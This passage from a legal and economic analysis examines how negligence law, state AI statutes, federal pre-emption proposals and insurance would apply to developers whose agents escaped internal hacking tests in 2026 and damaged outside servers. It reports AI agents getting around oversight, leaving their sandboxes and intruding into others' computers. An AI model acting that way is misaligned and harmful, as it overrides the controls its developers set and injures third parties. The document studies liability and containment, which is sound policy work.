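| Law | Isolation and monitoring | Internal use | Deadline for an incident report | Whether the Hugging Face intrusion meets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (from January 2026) | No minimum; the developer must follow its own framework | The framework must cover it; regular summaries go to the state | 15 days from discovery | Probably not |
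| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No minimum; the framework must be detailed | As in California | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Probably not |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027, audits from 2028) | No minimum; an auditor checks compliance each year | As in California | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Probably not |
| EU AI Act (these duties from August 2025) | The developer must mitigate systemic risks, with no fixed minimum | Doubtful for a model that never reaches the market | Without undue delay; five days for a cyberattack under the voluntary code | Probably, for GPT-5.6 Sol; doubtful for the research model |

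### When breaking a statute proves breach

Breaking a safety statute, such as the rule against running a red light, can itself establish breach. Lawyers call this *negligence per se*. In California, section 669 of the Evidence Code presumes that a defendant failed to take due care if four conditions are met:

1. The defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation.
2. The violation caused death or injury to a person or property.
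3. The injury resulted from the kind of event that the law was meant to prevent.
4. The victim belonged to the class of people whom the law was meant to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a sensible person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

The third condition comes from cases like *Gorris v. Scott* (1874). A British order required ships to carry animals in pens, to stop disease from spreading. A shipowner provided no pens, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved the sheep, but the claim failed because the order was not meant to prevent drowning.

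A developer could similarly argue that SB 53 is about disasters that kill dozens of people or cost a billion dollars, not an intrusion that costs a hosting company a few million. The claimant would answer that lawmakers feared exactly this kind of event, a cyberattack by a model outside human control, and that only the scale differed. This answer is reasonable, but the thresholds appear throughout the statute, and a judge could well find them decisive.

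Some statutory violations cannot support a negligence claim because they did not cause the harm. If a developer reported an incident to the state a week late, a timely confidential report would rarely have protected the victim. Failing to file the disclosure statement that New York and Illinois require would not cause an intrusion either.

A claimant's case would be strongest where the developer had made a specific promise about containment. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to pausing any run in which an agent gets around oversight. Staff see this happen but let the run continue, and two weeks later agents in that run wipe a stranger's server. The developer has violated SB 53 by not following its framework, and pausing the run would have prevented the damage. Because specific promises make such claims easier, developers have a reason to write vague frameworks, though New York's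 requirement of detail may partly offset this.

The RAISE Act and the engrossed Illinois bill both provide that they create no private right of action. This may not rule out negligence per se, because the victim would be suing for negligence and using the statute only to prove breach. But some courts refuse to let victims enforce a statute indirectly. A claimant in any of the three states should therefore also offer the broken promise as ordinary evidence of carelessness, as California allows for a company's internal safety rules.

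Negligence per se establishes only breach, so the rules on pure economic loss still apply. SB 53 defines property to include intangible property, so copied code might count towards its billion-dollar threshold, but that definition applies only within SB 53.

### When a developer has obeyed the law

Section 16 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts treats compliance with a statute as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find that the defendant should have taken further precautions. A driver who obeys the speed limit can be negligent for driving too fast in thick fog. Similarly, a developer that reads its logs every Monday, as its framework provides, could be negligent for leaving a hacking test unwatched for the rest of the week.

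The weight a court should give compliance depends on what the statute required. If a regulator had studied network barriers and approved a particular design, a developer that used it would have a strong defence. Compliance with SB 53 is much weaker evidence of reasonable care, because it mostly shows that the developer followed its own policies.

Section 16 does give a defendant complete protection in one situation, when a statute forbids the precaution that the defendant omitted. For example, if a secrecy law barred a developer from telling a foreign company about an intrusion, the company could not base its negligence claim on the developer's failure to warn it.

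The three state laws also preserve negligence claims. Each provides that its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies. In SB 53, the California legislature stated that public safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A developer would find it very hard to argue that these laws were meant to replace the common-law duty.

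### Safe harbours and California's laws of September 2026

A legislature can go further and create a *safe harbour*, which protects a company that meets certain conditions. California came close to creating one for AI developers. According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of Senate Bill 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have used the certificate as an affirmative defence. A later version replaced this with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care.

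The Governor signed a very different law on 9 September. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors, but developers don't have to use one. In a suit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make anyone liable.

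Suppose a developer obtains a certificate in March, and in July a badly configured test lets its agents damage a stranger's servers. Under the early version of SB 813, the developer could have won even if the stranger proved carelessness. Under the presumption, the stranger would have had to rebut it with evidence. Claimants already have to prove breach, so the presumption would have changed less than it seems to, though jurors might have given it a lot of weight because it was official. Under the law as signed, a satisfactory audit in March is only one piece of evidence.

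A covered audit under SB 813 may not be very strong evidence in a negligence case. The bill defines it as a check on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. For containment, that law is mainly SB 53, so the audit may show only that the developer followed its own plan. An audit of customer products would also reveal little about a research network.

The Governor signed Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) at the same time. The official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public register of AI auditors, due by January 2029, and rules on their independence. The summary mentions no liability protection for developers. AB 1405 could still affect lawsuits indirectly, because jurors have more reason to trust an auditor with no financial stake in the company.

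A 2026 bill in the Utah Legislature would offer broader protection by creating a defence for conduct that a government body authorised or required, except in product liability suits. The bill is not specific to AI, but a similar law in California could protect a developer whose hacking test had official approval. Approval of the test would not necessarily cover leaving it connected to the internet.

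### Federal proposals as of December 2026

Congress could displace state law nationwide (*pre-emption*) and has tried to do so several times. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that an attempt at pre-emption through the annual defence bill also failed.

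The main House proposal began in June 2026 as a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. For three years, it would block state laws on how companies develop AI models but leave states free to regulate how people use them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that large developers would need independent audits every six months and could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the sponsors split the draft into separate bills and introduced its safety rules in July as the FRONTIER Act. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December.

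Whether such a law would stop a negligence claim depends on its wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a heart catheter burst inside a patient. A federal statute barred states from adding their own "requirements" for such devices, and the US Supreme Court held that this word covered negligence claims. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a boat's propeller killed a woman. A different federal statute barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" on boat safety, but the Court held that this phrase did not cover common-law claims, so her husband could sue.

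A claim over an internal hacking test would be particularly vulnerable to preemption by the House draft, because it concerns what a developer does before release. According to Tech Times, the draft would preempt state laws that "specifically" regulate model development, which suggests that general negligence law would survive. A rule written for AI, such as AB 316's bar on the autonomy defence, would be at greater risk. Saxena reports that the draft preserves general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights statutes. Negligence law is mostly judge-made, so claimants would be much safer if Congress expressly preserved it too.

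Federal law might block a negligence claim even if the statute preserves common-law claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued that her car should have had an airbag. The federal statute preserved common-law claims, but regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices, and the Supreme Court held that her claim conflicted with that decision. If federal rules similarly let AI developers choose how to contain their agents, a developer would argue that a jury could not require a particular method.

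*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, describes a draft Senate bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. That duty would help the victim of an escaped agent only if victims could enforce it. If only the government could, the victim might lose a state claim without gaining a federal one. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a March draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would override state law only where it conflicts with the bill.

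The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would expand liability by treating AI systems as products and letting people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings and other defects. States could still give claimants stronger protection. But product claims are poorly suited to harm from internal tests, so a victim like Hugging Face might still have to rely on ordinary negligence.

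None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that the shape of any AI legislation was still unclear. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

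The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it neither creates nor removes a right to sue. It covers internal controls and outside auditors. If one of the companies ignored those commitments, a claimant could try to use them as evidence, much like an internal safety policy.

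## Whether liability produces more care than statutes require

SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois set no minimum standard for isolating or monitoring agents, so a developer can comply with them and still omit cheap precautions. The developer might take those precautions to avoid paying damages. Whether it does depends on how often victims would win compensation, and on how much it cares about damages compared with its reputation, customers and regulators.

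### Liability compared with regulation

The usual starting point is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. He identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the people creating it could pay for the harm, how likely they are to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that liability suits the typical tort, but that activities that seriously endanger health or the environment also need direct regulation.

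For AI agents, liability has an advantage over statutes because a developer knows its own network and what its agents have tried before, while an official writing one rule for every company does not. This advantage is smaller under negligence than under strict liability. Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that a court applying strict liability only has to measure the harm, while a court applying negligence must also work out what care was worthwhile.

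A court assesses a developer's care by examining one actual accident. Shavell (2012) argues in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that negligence is cheaper to enforce because courts examine conduct only after it causes harm, and that they should therefore examine it in more detail. A court could spend weeks on the advice that OpenAI's on-call staff gave on 27 June, which a regulator responsible for thousands of hacking tests could hardly do.

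The risk of bankruptcy and the chance of escaping suit both favour regulation over liability, because an escaped agent might cause more harm than its developer could pay for, and its victims might never find out whose agent it was. Administrative costs favour liability in one respect, since courts spend nothing on tests that harm nobody. But according to Shavell's survey, several estimates suggest that lawyers, courts and the parties' own time cost at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives.

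Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. Suppose a state required every developer to review its agents' network traffic once a day. That may be plenty for a company testing a customer-service agent and far too little for one testing a hacking agent. If the hacking agent's developer expects to pay for escapes, it has a reason to check more often than the rule requires. The rule also makes a company with little to lose from a lawsuit check at least once a day.

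### How often victims must recover

In the earlier example, a network filter costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million loss from 3% to 1%. The filter passes the Hand formula because it prevents $2 million of expected harm a year, which is more than it costs.

Suppose that victims would recover in only 40% of cases, because some never identify the developer and others can't prove their claim. Without the filter, the developer expects to pay 40% of $3 million, or $1.2 million. Under negligence, buying the filter costs $1 million and ends its liability, since courts excuse careful developers. Under strict liability, it would still owe 40% of the remaining $1 million in expected harm, bringing its total cost to $1.4 million. Buying the filter therefore saves the developer money under negligence but not under strict liability.

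| Rule and share of cases in which victims recover | Expected yearly cost without the filter | Expected yearly cost with the filter | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, 40% | $1.2 million | $1 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, 40% | $1.2 million | $1.4 million | No |
| Negligence, 30% | $0.9 million | $1 million | No |
| Strict liability, 60% | $1.8 million | $1.6 million | Yes |

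Strict liability fails to induce care if victims recover in less than half of cases, and negligence fails if they recover in less than a third. Negligence can work at a lower recovery rate because a careful developer doesn't have to pay for the accidents that its filter doesn't prevent.

The example assumes that the developer knows the probabilities, cares only about its expected costs, and can pay. It also assumes that the filter doesn't change the recovery rate under strict liability, and that damages cover the whole loss. If the law treated half of the $100 million as pure economic loss, victims would have to recover the other half in two thirds of cases before negligence liability made the filter worth buying.

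The developer's incentive to take care also depends on how victims prove causation. The filter would have stopped only two of every three escapes. If nobody can tell which ones, each victim can show a two-thirds likelihood that the filter would have prevented the loss, and can recover all of it. But if the logs show which escapes the filter would have stopped, the developer pays only for those. Its expected liability without the filter then falls to $800,000, and the filter costs more than it saves the developer. Better evidence would make the court's decisions more accurate but leave the developer with too little reason to take care.

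The problem is worse for a precaution that prevents fewer than half of the escapes. Suppose a $200,000 alarm would cut the chance of the loss from 3% to 2%. It would prevent $1 million of expected harm, but only one escape in three. Unless the evidence can show which escapes it would have stopped, no victim can prove causation, and the developer pays nothing for leaving it out. Hylton (2015), in *Causation and Care in Tort Law*, concludes more generally that negligence can produce too little or too much care once causation is considered.

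Courts could avoid this by awarding each victim a share of the loss equal to the probability that the developer's carelessness caused it. With the same 40% recovery rate, omitting the alarm would then cost the developer $400,000 in expected damages, so the developer would buy the alarm. Shavell shows that such proportional liability can restore the right incentive if courts can estimate the probabilities.

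Larger awards could also make up for the cases in which victims recover nothing. Shavell's formula divides the harm by the chance that the developer has to pay, so a 40% chance would justify $250 million in damages for a $100 million loss. California courts usually could not award that much for ordinary carelessness, because punitive damages there require malice, oppression or fraud.

### Court error

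Courts sometimes find careful companies negligent. Suppose they do so in a quarter of the cases in which a careless developer would have had to pay damages. A developer with the filter would then expect to pay $100,000 in damages, for a total cost of $1.1 million. That is still less than $1.2 million, so it buys the filter. If courts were wrong in half of these cases, negligence liability would give the developer no reason to prefer the filter.

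Uncertainty can also produce too much care, because a company may add precautions only to make an adverse verdict less likely. Some of these will be paperwork. If $50,000 of extra documentation stopped no agents but cut the error rate from 25% to 5%, it would still save the developer $80,000 in expected damages.

Even a well-run company will sometimes be at fault. It can choose its staffing and training, but it can't control every judgement an engineer makes on a night shift.

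### Insolvency

The threat of damages can't exceed what a company has to lose. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with assets of $5 billion faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of harm. It can spend $10 million to cut the risk to 1%, $50 million to cut it to 0.5%, or $200 million to cut it to 0.1%. The $200 million option is best for society because it costs $150 million more than the $50 million option but prevents another $800 million of expected harm.

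Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to choose either of the two better options. His numbers support this for the $50 million option, if victims always recover whatever the developer has. Under strict liability, the developer would spend only $10 million, because its total expected cost would then be $60 million, compared with $75 million if it spent $50 million. Under negligence, if a court accepted the $50 million option as reasonable care, choosing it would end the developer's liability, so its total cost would be $50 million instead of $60 million.

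But neither rule can make the $200 million option worth the money, because a developer that took no precautions would expect to lose only 2% of its $5 billion, or $100 million. If a court correctly required the $200 million option, the developer would do best to spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy, so a less demanding standard would produce more safety.

A tax equal to the expected harm would work better in this case, because a company can often afford the tax even if it couldn't pay for the disaster. The tax would be $2 billion at a 1% risk and $200 million at a 0.1% risk, so the safest option would become by far the cheapest. But the government would have to know the probabilities to set the tax. It could more easily require particular precautions, though it might choose the wrong ones.

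A lawsuit might make a company less careful. Ramakrishnan worries that a developer facing a ruinous claim could "gamble for resurrection" by taking further risks to try to earn enough to survive. If it already expects to go bankrupt, it has little more to lose from another accident. Negligence liability weakens this incentive somewhat, because the company might still win the first case and would not want the jury to hear about further reckless conduct. But a developer that responded to a huge claim by speeding up its research would be especially dangerous.

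### Insurance

Liability insurance can preserve the incentive to take care if the insurer knows what precautions the company has taken. The developer in the filter example would buy the filter to get a lower premium. If the insurer couldn't tell whether the filter was there, it would charge the same price either way, and full cover would leave the developer with no financial reason to buy it. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance may therefore reduce care when insurers can't observe precautions. Insurers usually limit this problem by making the customer pay part of any loss.

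Insurers had begun to avoid AI risks before the escapes of 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that insurers can add to general business policies to exclude harm arising from generative AI. Those policies often already excluded the loss of electronic data, so they might not have covered a wiped server anyway.

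An insurance exclusion leaves the whole loss with the company, which should make a rich developer more careful. But a small evaluator may be unable to pay, in which case the exclusion mostly hurts the victim. Exclusions also remove the insurer's financial reason to inspect the sandbox. An insurer that covered hacking tests could demand proof that the environment was offline before agreeing to pay for an escape.

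The largest developers may have little insurance relative to their risks. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. The full $300 million would cover the $100 million loss in the filter example, but only 0.15% of the losses in a $200 billion disaster.

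### Evidence from medicine

Nobody has measured how liability affects the containment of AI agents, and the evidence on liability's effects is mixed even in older fields. A review on Jotwell, a website where law professors review new scholarship, called the answer to whether tort law deters "maddeningly inconclusive" after four decades of research.

Some of the best evidence comes from American states that limited medical malpractice damages. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five that capped damages for non-economic losses, such as pain, between 2003 and 2005. To account for nationwide trends, they compared the change in patient safety in those states with the change in other states over the same period. Hospital safety generally fell after the caps, according to their abstract, as reproduced by Public Citizen. AHRQ's *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022), a summary from the federal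 agency for healthcare research, describes the result as higher rates of preventable adverse events.

In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena found a much smaller effect. They estimated from the effects of damage caps and similar reforms that liability plays "at most a modest role" in improving care. They used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008, and their broader measures included deaths in hospital, avoidable admissions and cancer screening.

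The two findings are compatible, since liability might prevent some hospital accidents without doing much for cancer screening. Frakes and Jena also suggest that malpractice law has little effect because it mostly holds doctors to the customs of their profession. They found signs that doctors responded more when states changed the standard. This is a good reason not to judge AI developers by industry custom, because a developer that already does what its competitors do would then gain nothing in court by doing more.

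Zabinski and Black's result gives some support to the idea that liability adds something to regulation, because American hospitals were already heavily regulated. But damage caps limit the size of awards without removing the right to sue, and a cap on compensation for pain would hardly affect a claim over a wrecked server. Hospitals also treat enough patients to learn from their accident rates, whereas a developer may get no useful feedback until an agent escapes.

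### Evidence from driving and data breaches

No-fault motor insurance is a closer test of what happens when people lose the right to sue. Some states adopted no-fault laws in the 1970s, under which injured people claim from their own insurer and can sue the other driver only for serious injuries. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia analysed data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that no-fault laws increased traffic deaths by about 6%.

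Traffic law applied throughout, so their result suggests that liability had been producing care beyond what the statutes achieved. The result is not conclusive, since an earlier RAND study by David Loughran found no significant link between no-fault laws and fatal accidents. A careless driver may also die in the crash, so drivers have a strong reason to be careful even if nobody can sue them. A developer doesn't suffer the damage to a stranger's server, so liability may matter more for developers. But a company can calculate the odds of a lawsuit and decide that they are too low to matter.

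Data breaches resemble escaped agents more closely, because the victims are outsiders whose losses are hard to prove. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to study state laws that require companies to tell people when their data has leaked. They estimated that these laws reduced identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1%. Companies may have improved their security to avoid the embarrassment of disclosing a breach, or people may have protected themselves after learning of one. Either explanation supports a duty to warn owners when an agent has entered their computers.

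*Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (2014), by Romanosky, David Hoffman and Acquisti, examined more than 230 federal suits and found that only about 4% of reported breaches led to one. A company's odds of being sued were 3.5 times greater when people had suffered financial harm, and six times lower when it had offered them free credit monitoring.

If only 4% of escapes led to a successful claim, negligence would fall far short of the one-third recovery rate that the filter requires. The real rate might be higher, because a company with a wrecked server has more reason to sue than a customer whose email address has leaked. But victims of many data breaches learn whom to sue from a legally required letter, which the owner of a computer that an escaped agent entered may never receive.

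### What developers changed in 2026

Developers did take precautions in 2026 that no statute required. The dates suggest that they were mostly reacting to incidents.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 July | OpenAI took the package service offline, fixed the flaw and removed a shared credential from new runs | An internal alert on 5 July |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of its research model | It had identified its agents as the intruders on 20 July and told the public on 21 July |
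| 30 July | Anthropic disclosed three breaches | OpenAI's announcement nine days earlier |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood published theirs | Five weeks of publicity, and a letter from state attorneys general |
| Late September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | The escape of 20 September |
| 28 September | OpenAI proposed safety documentation for frontier training runs | Florida filed its motion the same day, and LASST sued the next day |
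| 18 November | OpenAI endorsed training without live internet access | California had sued two days earlier |

The main changes came before anyone had sued over an escaped agent, and OpenAI's proposals of 28 September and 18 November must have taken longer to write than the day or two that separated them from the lawsuits. The lawsuits therefore can't explain most of what OpenAI did. Liability may still have been a cause, since a company's lawyers would have started to worry about claims as soon as they learned of the intrusion.

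Statutes may explain more of OpenAI's care than they first appear to. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own rule on safeguards during development, so the company had a legal reason to tighten its controls in August, when it said a model might have reached the Critical level. But no statute required it to write that rule or to stop using the research model in July.

The money at stake also suggests that damages were not the main concern. Hugging Face had said it didn't want a legal fight, and much of its loss might not have been recoverable. OpenAI's investigation alone used 3 million GPU hours, and pausing the training of its best models must have cost far more than any likely award to Hugging Face. A reasonable company would still consider future claims, because another escape could cause much greater damage and a jury would be less forgiving after July.

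Reputation is probably a better explanation than liability for care beyond what statutes require. Few companies want to buy agents from a developer that can't control its own, and bad publicity brings attention from legislators and state attorneys general. Staff may also have pressed for changes, though no public evidence shows how much influence they had.

Liability and reputation overlap, however. Ramakrishnan cites empirical studies which found that the reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the money they lose. A lawsuit can uncover internal messages that journalists and regulators would otherwise never see. He also cites evidence that private lawyers' investigations have helped start car recalls. LASST's suit could therefore influence OpenAI even if it wins no damages.

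Chatbot lawsuits are a useful comparison. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. This timing suggests that liability led to more care, and does so more strongly than anything in the table, but a federal inquiry into chatbots and a Senate hearing that September may also have contributed.

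Negligence liability gives a company a reason to test its models, because it may need to cite the tests in its defence. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI responded to the Raine suit by citing its testing, its published safety results and the guardrails in its models. Ramakrishnan also says that under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that good precautions may save it from bankruptcy. Under strict liability the lawyer couldn't say this, and engineers and business staff might make more of the decisions on their own.

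Direct evidence of such advice would be hard to find because attorney-client privilege usually protects it. Securities filings are one of the few public sources. If the nonprofits that sued in November describe Anthropic's filing correctly, the company has thought about losses too large for the insurance industry to cover. But companies list many risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from investors, and a warning doesn't show that the company spent anything to reduce the risk. A decision to delay or redesign a test because of its likely legal cost would be better evidence, but no developer seems to have published one.

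### The disincentive to investigate

Ramakrishnan's strongest criticism of liability is that it discourages developers from looking for risks and disclosing them. A developer can cite its investigations as proof of care, but they also create a record of what it knew, which claimants can use to prove causation or ask for punitive damages. Manufacturers of toxic substances have long faced the same temptation not to test their products.

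He thinks the problem is worse for AI, because the leading companies have most of the expertise and information needed to understand the risks. Regulators can also order makers of drugs or cars to test their products. Replacing negligence with strict liability wouldn't solve the problem, since evidence that an agent caused the harm would become even more valuable to a claimant.

Suppose a developer discovers from old logs that one of its agents caused $10 million of damage, and the victim doesn't know who was responsible. If the developer comes forward, it has a 60% chance of having to pay, for an expected cost of $6 million. If it says nothing, there is a 10% chance that the victim will find out and recover in full, for an expected cost of $1 million. Staying silent lowers the developer's expected cost by $5 million, so a developer that anticipates this choice may prefer not to read the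 logs.

The events of 2026 don't fully support this fear. OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control, according to California, and Anthropic disclosed its own breaches. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood question its account of what the agents did. But the agreed limits on their investigation excluded the company's safeguards and response, which a negligence claimant would most want to read about. One would expect such limits from a company worried about lawsuits, though there may have been other reasons for them, such as the six days available.

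Ramakrishnan suggests several laws that could reduce the problem. A developer that loses a tort case could owe extra damages if it failed to discover and disclose the incident, or did not employ credible outside investigators. After a catastrophe, a developer's directors and officers could be personally liable if they did not arrange for such investigators.

In the example, the total payment for a concealed incident would have to reach $60 million, six times the victim's loss, before concealing it cost the company as much as disclosing it. If independent auditors raised the chance of discovery to 30% by reading the logs, $20 million would be enough. Penalties and audits therefore work much better together. The auditors would need the logs themselves, because a company can easily leave an embarrassing incident out of a summary.

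Ramakrishnan also proposes penalising a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable company had adopted. This would reward companies for watching their most careful competitor. It might also tempt them to agree quietly that nobody should be the first to adopt a new precaution, which is a real danger in an industry with so few companies.

Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes a bargain in which developers receive immunity from liability in return for outside audits and public disclosures. In principle, a company that can't be sued has no legal reason to hide its mistakes. But immunity would also remove the incentive negligence law gives it to do more than the auditor asks. If the audit only checked compliance with SB 53, the public would give up negligence claims for very little in return. Haykel also discusses compensation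 schemes that pay victims without proof of fault. These would help a small company with a wrecked server, but they would make developers more careful only if riskier developers paid more into them.

American aviation law offers more limited protection. Under federal law, people suing over a crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's report as evidence, but they can use the underlying facts and call their own experts. A similar rule for AI could keep an independent investigator's conclusions out of evidence while leaving logs, alerts and staff messages available to victims. Developers could then be more candid with investigators, though they could still be held liable.

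Such a rule would work only if developers had to report incidents they would rather keep quiet. Current state laws don't require them to report most of these. A duty to notify the owner of any computer an agent enters without permission would cover far more cases. It would also raise the share of victims who can sue, and in the filter example that share determines whether the developer takes the precaution.

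Ramakrishnan has become less confident in liability. In 2024, he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature, partly because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. In his 2026 article, he writes that these abilities are now emerging and that independent parties need legal power to check whether developers are investigating and reducing their risks before anyone gets hurt.
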